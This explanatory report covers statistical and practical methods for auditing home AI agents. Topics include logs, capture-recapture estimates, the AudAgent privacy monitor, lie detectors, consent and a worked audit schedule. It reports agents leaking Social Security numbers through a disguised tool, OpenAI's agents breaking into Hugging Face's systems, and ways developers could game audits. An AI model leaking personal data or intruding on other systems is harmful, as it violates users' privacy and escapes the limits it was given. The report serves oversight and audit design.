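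The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. An agent that buys groceries probably won't count as high-risk. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the act also doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. Zhao wants anyone who makes a claim about an agent to name the policy, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds.

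Suppose a developer says its agent asked before every purchase over $50 in March. One $60 purchase without approval disproves the claim, even if half the records are missing. To confirm it, the auditor needs evidence that the list of purchases is complete. Without that evidence, if the auditor finds no violations, they cannot tell whether the claim is true.

Digital signatures and linked entries can show that nobody changed a log after the agent wrote it, but they can't reveal an event that was never logged. A genuine record can also cover only part of an event. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that took digital fingerprints of pages at 3,413 web addresses. At 74 of them, its tool stopped at exactly its limit of about eight megabytes. The fingerprints were correct, but they may have covered only the first part of each page. An agent's log could also be genuine but incomplete if it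 stops when the internet connection drops at night.

An auditor can sometimes estimate what is missing by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose that an agent's log holds 900 orders, shops' records hold 800, and 720 orders appear in both. The log contains 720 of the shops' 800 orders, or 90 percent. If it contains 90 percent of all orders, the total is

900 / 0.9 = 1,000.

The two lists together hold 980 different orders, so about 20 are missing from both. This works only if the lists lose orders independently.

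Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method by replaying agents' sessions and shutting down the programs that carried the logs. The 95 percent range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs because of data problems. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to just under 90 percent, below the study's standard.

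The method depended on a record of the end state, which is what the agents' work had left behind. With only the two activity logs, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, so a second log from the same developer may add little to the first. In a separate simulation, where losses were a fifth more common among actions that left no trace in the end state, the success rate fell to 19 percent, and the drop could not be detected from the results.

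### Bank, shop and insurer records

For a home agent, the nearest equivalent to an end state is probably other companies' records. A bank knows the date, amount and seller of each payment, but usually not the item or whether a person or an agent chose it. A shop knows the item and whether the customer returned it. An insurer hears about a robot that floods a kitchen, but rarely about damage that costs less than the deductible. None of them records an agent's rude answer or its failure to respond to a call for help.

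These companies have little reason to falsify records in an AI developer's favor, unless the developer also runs the shop. The bigger problem is privacy, since a year of card payments can reveal an illness, a religion or an affair. To limit what the auditor sees, the payments could be compared with the agent's log on the family's own computer. The family could then mark the unmatched payments they made themselves and send the auditor only the rest. If the auditor instead asked only for payments that match the log, they would miss the purchases that the log omits.

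### AudAgent and other checks on the device

*AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool of this kind, which checks whether an agent's use of personal data follows its privacy policy. Four language models first read the policy and list which data it covers, how and why the company collects them, who may receive them and how long the company keeps them. AudAgent keeps the entries that at least three models agree on. If each model is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, agreement by three of the four raises confidence in an entry to 94 percent. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure is probably lower.

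While the agent works, a program on the user's device looks for personal data in the text that the agent receives and sends. AudAgent compares each use of that data with the list, shows problems on a live diagram and can block them. Users can add their own rules. In one demonstration, a user forbade sending personal email addresses to outside tools and asked the agent to find out more about a friend, Bob. The agent put Bob's email address into a web search. AudAgent flagged the search because it broke the user's rule, although the developer's policy allowed it.

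Zheng and colleagues also gave Social Security numbers to agents built on four companies' models. All four refused to put a number into a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one that saves a file, the Claude and Gemini agents used it without giving a warning, the DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation, and only the GPT-4o agent refused. A rule built into AudAgent could block all four agents. The rule is crude, since it would also stop an agent from filling in a tax return. The models tested are also old.

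AudAgent's accuracy is a more lasting concern. On one set of 100 prompts, it found 75 percent of the personal data, and 86 percent of its detections were correct. On a harder set, it found 52 percent, and 64 percent of its detections were correct. A week without alerts is therefore weak evidence that the agent kept to its policy. AudAgent adds only 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to each task, after a start-up of about four seconds.

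AudAgent assumes that the program controlling the agent runs on the user's device. Muse runs in the cloud, so a tool running in the home couldn't monitor what Muse sends to other companies. An agent can also follow a permissive policy and still share more than its users would like.

AudAgent informs the user, but an auditor needs results from many homes. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), by Google researchers, describes one way to collect them. Devices encrypt data and upload them with a list of permitted uses. Secure hardware processes the data without letting even the company running the system see them, and releases only totals with random noise added. Outsiders can verify that the system works this way. The data still leave the home, so families have to trust the hardware. The noise also hides rare problems, because an error of 50 makes a count of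 12 wrong purchases useless, though it hardly matters in a count of 4,000.

### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Developers and auditors argue mostly about access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, asked to what extent extra data or computing power can replace that access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many examples it received, and how large the auditor itself was.

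What helped the auditor most depended on the task. In the first task, estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, it was more examples and larger auditing networks. Access to the model's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because an auditor with enough of the model's outputs can see the difference in them.

The second task was to detect a developer that reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor chose. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors who saw only the model's final answers scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. Access to the model's internals helped most.

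The third task was to detect lies by four language models. Detectors averaged a score of 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no access to the model's internal layers, 0.92 with 100 examples and access to one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and access to that layer. But the detectors with the most data and access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and averaged only 0.67 on new kinds.

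The first two tasks used small models built for the experiment, so the exact trade-offs won't carry over to home agents, though the reasoning behind them probably will. To find out whether an agent favors sellers who pay its developer, an auditor needs records of many purchases and the prices of the alternatives more than access to the model's internals. The auditor can guard against substituted responses by buying ordinary subscriptions, so that the answers don't pass through the developer's staff. Lie detectors aren't yet reliable enough to certify an agent, because the lies that matter may be of a kind the detectors weren't trained on.

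Auditors can't count on deep access. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved.

### Volunteers and consent in a shared home

Volunteer households can connect the log with what happened. An interviewer can look at the pill box with the woman who uses it and ask about Tuesday. But the families who agree may differ from the rest. Suppose that 20 percent agree, and that the agent causes harm in 2 percent of their homes but in 5 percent of the others. The true rate is

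0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4 percent,

more than twice what the auditor sees. Volunteers may also read approval screens more carefully because someone is studying them. The auditor can check this by comparing how long they took to approve purchases before and after they joined.

The account holder can't consent for everyone else. Smart homes also record people who have no control over the devices, whom researchers call "bystanders". Domestic workers are often bystanders with little say over the devices, according to *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026). *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) found that when companies' privacy policies mention bystanders, it is typically in obscure disclaimers meant to make the device's owner responsible.

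Requiring everyone's agreement would be simple but would exclude too many homes. If two residents and three regular carers each have a 90 percent chance of agreeing, all five will agree only about 59 percent of the time. Homes with the most carers, where an agent's mistakes may matter most, would be the most likely to be excluded. It would be better to let each person opt out and to omit that person's hours from the data. A carer may fear for her job if her employer learns that she refused, so the auditor should ask her privately and also omit some random hours in every home, so that missing hours don't reveal a refusal.

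For short visits, *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) recommends guest modes that ask people before collecting their data, and a way for them to have data deleted. Pausing collection is simpler, but then the auditor learns nothing about how the agent treats guests. The auditor can learn some of this by sending actors to visit a test home. For children, a parent's permission is necessary but shouldn't override the child's objection.

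*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) notes that asking for consent once is rarely enough, because people's minds change with illness, staff rotate and relatives visit. Some older people feel safer with monitoring, while others reject it even when it could help them. The auditor should ask again every few months and treat switching a device off as a refusal, even if the person can't explain why they did it.

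The law limits recording too. US federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one participant agrees, but about a dozen states, including California, generally require everyone's consent. A homeowner who accepts a microphone in the kitchen can't consent for two guests who talk there alone. In Europe, data protection law exempts purely household activities, but the exemption doesn't cover an outside auditor. The auditor needs a legal basis for using the recordings and must meet stricter conditions for health information. Activity records avoid some of these problems because they needn't include sound or pictures, but they still contain other people's messages.

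Entering the home is harder still. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1967 that even government housing inspectors normally need consent or a warrant to enter a home. A private auditor can't get a warrant and so needs consent, and a clause in the developer's terms of service is a poor substitute for asking residents in person.

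## An audit scheme for home AI agents, worked through with numbers

An auditor can check only a tiny share of what a home AI agent does, so the choice of tasks and dates largely decides what the audit can find. The illustrative scheme below uses invented figures. The agent works in 200,000 homes and does 4 million tasks a day, or 20 per home. One task in 50,000 fails seriously, which on the severity grid means that it causes actual harm or immediate danger. That makes 80 serious failures a day across all homes, or about one every seven years in an average home. The auditor doesn't know the failure rate and has to estimate it.

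A full audit in this scheme combines a random sample of tasks, a sample of risky tasks and an estimate of unreported incidents. A random schedule and a set of triggers determine when the audit takes place.

### Step 1: a random sample of tasks

The auditor picks 30,000 tasks at random from a month of activity records, and reviewers check each one against receipts, messages or the family's account. On average the sample will contain

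30,000 / 50,000 = 0.6

serious failures. The chance that it contains none is

(1 − 1/50,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.55.

The auditor will therefore probably find nothing, even though the agent causes 80 serious failures a day.

A clean sample still limits how bad the agent can be. If a share *p* of tasks fail, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls as *p* rises. The auditor looks for the rate at which a clean sample would happen only 5 percent of the time:

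(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or even no complications. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records match a description, uses 2.3/*n*, the equivalent for 90 percent confidence. It notes that the limit is slightly too cautious when the same record can't be drawn twice, as in this audit.

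For 30,000 clean tasks, the limit is one failure in 10,000, or 400 failures a day. The 95 percent confidence means that an agent with a failure rate above this limit would produce a clean sample less than 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit.

The auditor would need 150,000 clean tasks to bring the limit down to one in 50,000. But requiring a clean sample of that size for a certificate would fail many good agents. An agent with a true rate of one in 500,000, ten times better than the limit, would still have about a 26 percent chance of at least one serious failure in the sample. Auditors should publish the estimated range and shouldn't treat a single failure as disqualifying.

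Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose an auditor thinks failure rates of one in 50,000 and one in 100,000 tasks are equally likely. A clean sample of 30,000 tasks is 0.74 times as likely under the worse rate as under the better one, so the auditor's probability for the worse rate should fall only from 50 to about 43 percent. It would take about 230,000 tasks to make a clean result ten times less likely under the worse rate than under the better one. Common failures can be detected with much smaller samples. Kaur calculates that if 1 percent of trials cause harm, 299 trials have less than a 5 percent chance of all being clean.

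The random sample is still useful. If one task in 500 goes wrong in a minor way, such as a late grocery order, the sample should contain about 60 of these failures, enough to estimate their rate to within roughly a quarter. Kaur also argues that test inputs must resemble what the model meets in use. Randomly sampled real tasks meet this requirement, and the agent had no test to recognize because it was doing the tasks for a family.

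Two practical problems weaken the sample. Reviewers miss some failures, and if they catch only 80 percent, the limit for a clean sample rises from one in 10,000 to one in 8,000. Tasks from the same home also tend to fail together, because they share the same settings and memories. If the auditor takes 20 tasks from each of 1,500 homes and the correlation between tasks in a home is 0.05, the 30,000 tasks are worth only about

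30,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.05) ≈ 15,400

independent ones. Taking one task from each of 30,000 homes avoids this and reveals less about each family, but the auditor then has to get consent from 20 times as many homes.

### Step 2: more checks where failures are likely

Assume that payments, medicines and door locks make up 2 percent of the agent's tasks but 80 percent of its serious failures. That is 80,000 high-risk tasks a day with 64 failures, or one in 1,250. A sample of 30,000 from this group can be expected to contain

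30,000 / 1,250 = 24

serious failures, compared with 0.6 in the random sample. The auditor can now read 24 cases, look for common causes and grade them.

The auditor must apply this sample's failure rate only to the 80,000 high-risk tasks, because it is 40 times the overall rate. That gives an estimate of 64 failures a day. With 24 failures in the sample, the 95 percent range from chance alone is about 41 to 95 a day.

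The sample also leaves out the other 98 percent of tasks, so the auditor should use part of it for them. With 20,000 high-risk and 10,000 ordinary tasks, the auditor can still expect 16 high-risk failures. But about 96 percent of the time, the ordinary tasks will contain no serious failure. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of one failure in 3,333 tasks, or nearly 1,200 a day, although the true number is 16 a day.

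Combining the high-risk and ordinary groups into one total can be misleading. The agent does 3.92 million ordinary tasks a day, so each one in the sample counts as 392 tasks in the estimate. In 96 percent of audits, the sample will contain no ordinary failures, and the estimated total will average 64 failures a day, which is too low. In most of the rest, one ordinary failure will raise the estimate to about 456. Across many audits the estimates average the correct 80, but a single audit will come close to that only if its sample happens to include more high-risk failures than usual.

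*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same difficulty in importance sampling, a method that draws more samples from where failures are likely and then reweights them to correct for this. If the method rarely samples an important kind of failure, a few cases get very large weights and the estimate can collapse. A home auditor who forgot to classify messages to doctors as high-risk would have this problem.

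The usual formula for estimating a total as precisely as possible would take about 23,000 of the 30,000 tasks from the ordinary group, because that group is so large. The auditor would then expect to find only about five serious failures, and the estimated total would still have a typical error of 59 a day. It seems better to spend most of the reviewers' time on high-risk tasks and publish a separate result for each group. Conventional software can check far more of the ordinary tasks, for example by comparing orders with receipts. Checking a million should turn up about four serious failures, if they are of a kind the software can detect.

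The auditor can also adjust the sample during the audit. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) suggests retraining a model after each round to predict which cases will score badly, and using those predictions to choose the next cases. Ordinary confidence limits can fail when auditors choose cases this way or stop as soon as they like the result, so the paper provides limits that remain valid. It also warns that a failure in a case the auditor invented may affect very few real users, and that finding no failures in such cases doesn't rule out failures elsewhere.

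*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes spot checks inside AI companies. It similarly recommends choosing some audits by warning signs and some at random, so that trends remain meaningful. If a quarter of the items would fail, 17 random checks have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one failure. For the home agent, the same chance requires checking about 230,000 random tasks, or about 5,800 high-risk ones.

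### Step 3: estimating the incidents that nobody reported

Sampling finds failures that nobody complained about, but it takes a lot of reviewers' time. The auditor can also compare lists of known incidents, as the Inspector General did with hospital bills and falls. For example, in one month the developer might list 60 incidents in which the agent left a door unlocked, while users and insurers report 50, with 20 incidents appearing on both lists.

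The developer recorded 40 percent of the incidents that users and insurers reported. As with orders missing from an agent's log, the overlap gives an estimated total of

60 × 50 / 20 = 150.

The two lists contain 90 different incidents, so about 60 more are on neither. This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists first used it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing them.

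Small overlaps make the estimate unstable. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study that matched two sets of disease reports, uses a correction by the statistician Chapman:

(60 + 1) × (50 + 1) / (20 + 1) − 1 ≈ 147.

The accompanying formula gives a 95 percent range of about 109 to 186. This range accounts only for chance and assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other.

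Home agents will often break that assumption. If users complain to the developer as well as to their insurer, the developer may add those incidents to its list. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured", because one source passed them to another and they reveal nothing about the total. Say that 10 of the 20 shared incidents reached the developer this way. Without them, its list would have 50 incidents and the overlap would be 10, so the estimate would be

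50 × 50 / 10 = 250.

Conspicuous failures cause the same bias. A door left unlocked overnight may go unnoticed unless a burglar comes through it, so the overlap consists mostly of conspicuous cases and the estimate is too low.

Lists can also avoid each other. If the developer quickly pays people who complain to it, they may never contact an insurer. If this kept 10 incidents off the second list that would otherwise have been on both, the estimate without the payments would be

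60 × 60 / 30 = 120,

so 150 is too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease records, describes both kinds of bias and recommends at least three sources, because two can't reveal whether they depend on each other.

A third list helps, but it doesn't settle how many cases are missing. Jones and colleagues estimated the number of people in England with drug problems from lists of those in treatment, under arrest and on probation. Four models matched the data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains why better statistics can't remove this problem. Any estimate of the missing cases depends on an assumption about how they relate to the known ones, and that assumption can't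 be tested using the known cases. The paper concludes that researchers who can't justify such an assumption shouldn't publish an estimate.

Two lists can be enough to estimate a total when one is nearly complete. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared official death records for 2015 with a list that *The Guardian* compiled from news reports. It found 487 deaths on both lists, 599 only on the newspaper's and 36 only in the official records, and estimated a total of 1,166. The official records had identified 45 percent of that total. Assuming a strong dependence between the lists raised the estimate only to 1,233, because the newspaper had already found about nine in ten of the deaths. In the unlocked-door example, 60 of the 150 incidents are guesses, so the estimate depends more on what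 is assumed about the lists.

The auditor can avoid the assumption by making one of the lists a random sample. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call this an "anchor stream". In their example, researchers checked the medical records of 200 randomly chosen breast cancer patients in Atlanta and combined the results with existing reports of recurrences. The reports didn't need to be representative, because the random choice of patients didn't depend on them.

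If the home agent handles 300,000 door-lock tasks a month, the auditor could check a random tenth. A typical sample would contain 15 failures, 6 of them already on the developer's list and 9 new. Each new one stands for ten, so the total is

60 + 9 / 0.1 = 150.

The 95 percent range is now wider, at about 94 to 206, but it doesn't depend on who complains to whom. It is valid only if reviewers recognize failures correctly and the activity record includes every door-lock task.

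If the auditor can't take the sample, the lists still give a useful minimum. At least 90 incidents happened, however dependent the lists are on each other, and the developer listed only 60, so the developer missed at least a third. An auditor can publish that minimum with much more confidence than the estimate of 150.

### Step 4: a random date with a maximum gap

The evidence from nursing homes favors a steady risk of inspection over a predictable date. An independent office could therefore draw lots each month and start a full audit with a chance of one in 12. This averages one audit a year, but the chance of going two years without one is

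(11/12)^24 ≈ 12 percent.

Audit results become less informative as the gap between audits grows. In the model by Gandhi and colleagues, the regulator's uncertainty about a nursing home's changing quality is about 6 percent of its maximum right after an inspection and rises toward 53 percent. An audit of an AI agent can become useless much faster if the agent gets a new model. The office should therefore set a maximum gap, which requires either more audits or more predictable ones. The costs below assume $500,000 per full audit.

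| Monthly chance | Maximum gap | Audits per year | Yearly cost | Audits with a date the developer can predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | None | 1.00 | $500,000 | 0% |
| 1 in 12 | 24 months | 1.14 | $570,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 12 | 18 months | 1.26 | $630,000 | 23% |
| 1 in 20 | 18 months | 1.00 | $500,000 | 42% |

The last column counts audits that happen only because the limit has arrived. An 18-month limit with the original lottery seems a reasonable compromise. It costs about $130,000 a year more than having no limit, and the developer can't be sure of the date until the 17th month has passed. Lowering the monthly chance to one in 20 avoids the extra cost but makes almost half of the audits predictable.

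Activity records give auditors some protection that nursing home inspectors don't have. Auditors can draw tasks from the whole period since the last audit, so careful behavior in the final month won't hide earlier problems. But long gaps between audits still do harm, because developers may delete old logs and few people will remember in November what the agent told them in March.

### Step 5: triggers for a full audit

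The monthly draw is random, so it doesn't take signs of trouble into account. Certain events should therefore trigger a full audit immediately, without changing the chances of selection in the next draw.

The clearest triggers for a full audit are a new underlying model and a new power, such as unlocking doors. Smaller updates come too often for a full audit each time. *agent-risk* (2026) examines how much of a change's risk can be established from existing logs before the changed agent runs. Its test uses cautious upper limits for the rates it estimates from the logs and doesn't certify the change if those limits are too loose.

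A gradual release supplies better evidence. If the developer first sends an update to 10,000 homes, those homes will produce 30,000 high-risk tasks in about a week. The old version would fail in about 24 of them. If the update doubles the failure rate, the auditor can expect 48 failures, and comparing the two samples has roughly an 80 percent chance of revealing the difference. If failures clearly increase, the developer should stop the release and the auditor should start the audit. Because the first 10,000 homes take on risk to protect everyone else, they should be homes that agreed to get updates early, and the auditor should check that their residents aren't all young and healthy.

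The threshold for flagging a cluster of complaints should be high enough that it is rarely reached by chance. If the independent reporting office normally gets four urgent reports a week about the agent, ten or more in a week would happen by chance about 0.8 percent of the time, or once every two to three years. If a fault tripled the number of reports, the office would have about a 75 percent chance of getting at least ten in the first week. The threshold should be lower for reports that concern people with dementia, since so few of their problems lead to a complaint.

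Legal duties to report incidents are too narrow to serve as the trigger. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", which it defines around death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an emptied savings account would probably not count. Goyal and colleagues note that even the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't have to be reported under the law.

Implausibly good reports should also trigger an audit. If a developer has been listing about 60 unlocked doors a month, a count of 35 or fewer would occur by chance in less than one month in a thousand. The developer may have fixed the lock software, but then reports from users and insurers should fall as well. If those stay at 50, the developer has probably become worse at recording incidents or stopped trying. The audit should come before any accusation, because punishing developers for a sudden improvement would discourage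 real improvements.

### How a developer could game each step

| Step | What the developer could do | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Leave failed tasks out of the record, or edit the ones the auditor picks | Bank payments without a matching task, or records that no longer match digital fingerprints taken before the draw |
| Sampling by risk | Label payments as ordinary errands | A falling share of high-risk tasks while payments in bank records stay level |
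| Comparing lists | Copy users' complaints onto its own list | Many entries dated just after a complaint, or a higher estimate from the random sample |
| Random schedule | Hold back risky updates until an audit ends | A burst of releases just after each audit |
| Triggers | Split a large update into small ones, or pay people to keep quiet | Growing differences from the last audited version, or refunds without a matching complaint |

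Copying complaints is the hardest to deal with, because a responsible developer should record them. If it added the 30 incidents that only users and insurers had reported, its list would grow to 90 and the overlap to 50, and the estimate would become

90 × 50 / 50 = 90.

The estimate would leave out the 60 unreported incidents, and the developer would seem to have recorded everything. The auditor should therefore have the developer mark how it learned of each incident, and use only those the developer found without a complaint.

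A developer that knows which tasks the auditor has picked need only alter those records to mislead the audit. The digital fingerprints in the table help prevent this. If the developer has to deposit a fingerprint of every record with the auditor each day, the auditor can detect later edits, though not anything falsified before the fingerprint was made.

### Who bears the cost

At three minutes per task, reviewing 30,000 tasks takes 1,500 hours. If the whole audit costs $500,000 and happens 1.26 times a year, it costs about $3.20 per home per year. The developer will probably pass this cost on to its customers, and few of them would notice.

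A small developer would find the audit much harder to afford. Under the rule of three, assurance depends on the number of tasks sampled and hardly at all on the number of homes, so an agent in 2,000 homes would need the same sample size, at about $315 per home. A regulator could accept weaker evidence for small products, because the same failure rate would harm a hundredth as many people. It could also charge every developer a fee per home and pay auditors from a common pool, much as the Gujarat experiment did. Users of large products would then subsidize audits of small ones, which seems acceptable if it keeps competitors in the market.

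The pool should also pay for audits triggered by complaints. If a developer had to pay $500,000 whenever ten people complained in a week, it would have a strong reason to make complaining difficult. A developer could still be required to repay the pool if the audit found that it had hidden incidents.

Audits take up time and reduce privacy for households and for the carers and relatives who appear in the records. An auditor who asks a family to spend an hour explaining 20 tasks should compensate them for it, but a large payment might persuade poorer families to accept an intrusion that richer ones refuse.

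### Homes that decline

All these calculations assume that the auditor can sample any home. In practice, some will refuse, and a larger sample of the others won't help. Suppose that 60 percent of homes agree, and that 24 of their 30,000 sampled high-risk tasks failed. If the agent fails equally often in the other 40 percent, it causes 64 high-risk failures a day. If it fails three times as often there, the number is

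0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 192 ≈ 115.

This is above the range of 41 to 95 that the sample seemed to support. Checking a million more tasks in the consenting homes would narrow that range without correcting it.

The auditor can correct for differences that it can see. Say that homes with visiting carers make up 10 percent of all homes but only 4 percent of those that agree, and that the agent fails in 32 of every 10,000 high-risk tasks there and in 7 elsewhere. The unadjusted rate is 8 in 10,000. Giving each kind of home its proper weight raises it to

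0.1 × 32 + 0.9 × 7 = 9.5.

Weighting can't correct for differences the auditor doesn't know about. For example, a son might refuse the audit because he uses the agent to control his mother's money.

The auditor can learn something about the homes that refuse without entering them or reading their records. Insurers could publish the total number of claims involving the agent, and the auditor could compare it with the number expected if all homes had claims at the same rate as the consenting ones. The auditor could also choose a few hundred refusing homes at random and ask each for perhaps a five-minute phone call about whether anything had gone wrong. Some would refuse that too, so the published result should give the share of homes that took part and show how the failure rate would change if the agent failed two or three times as often in the rest.
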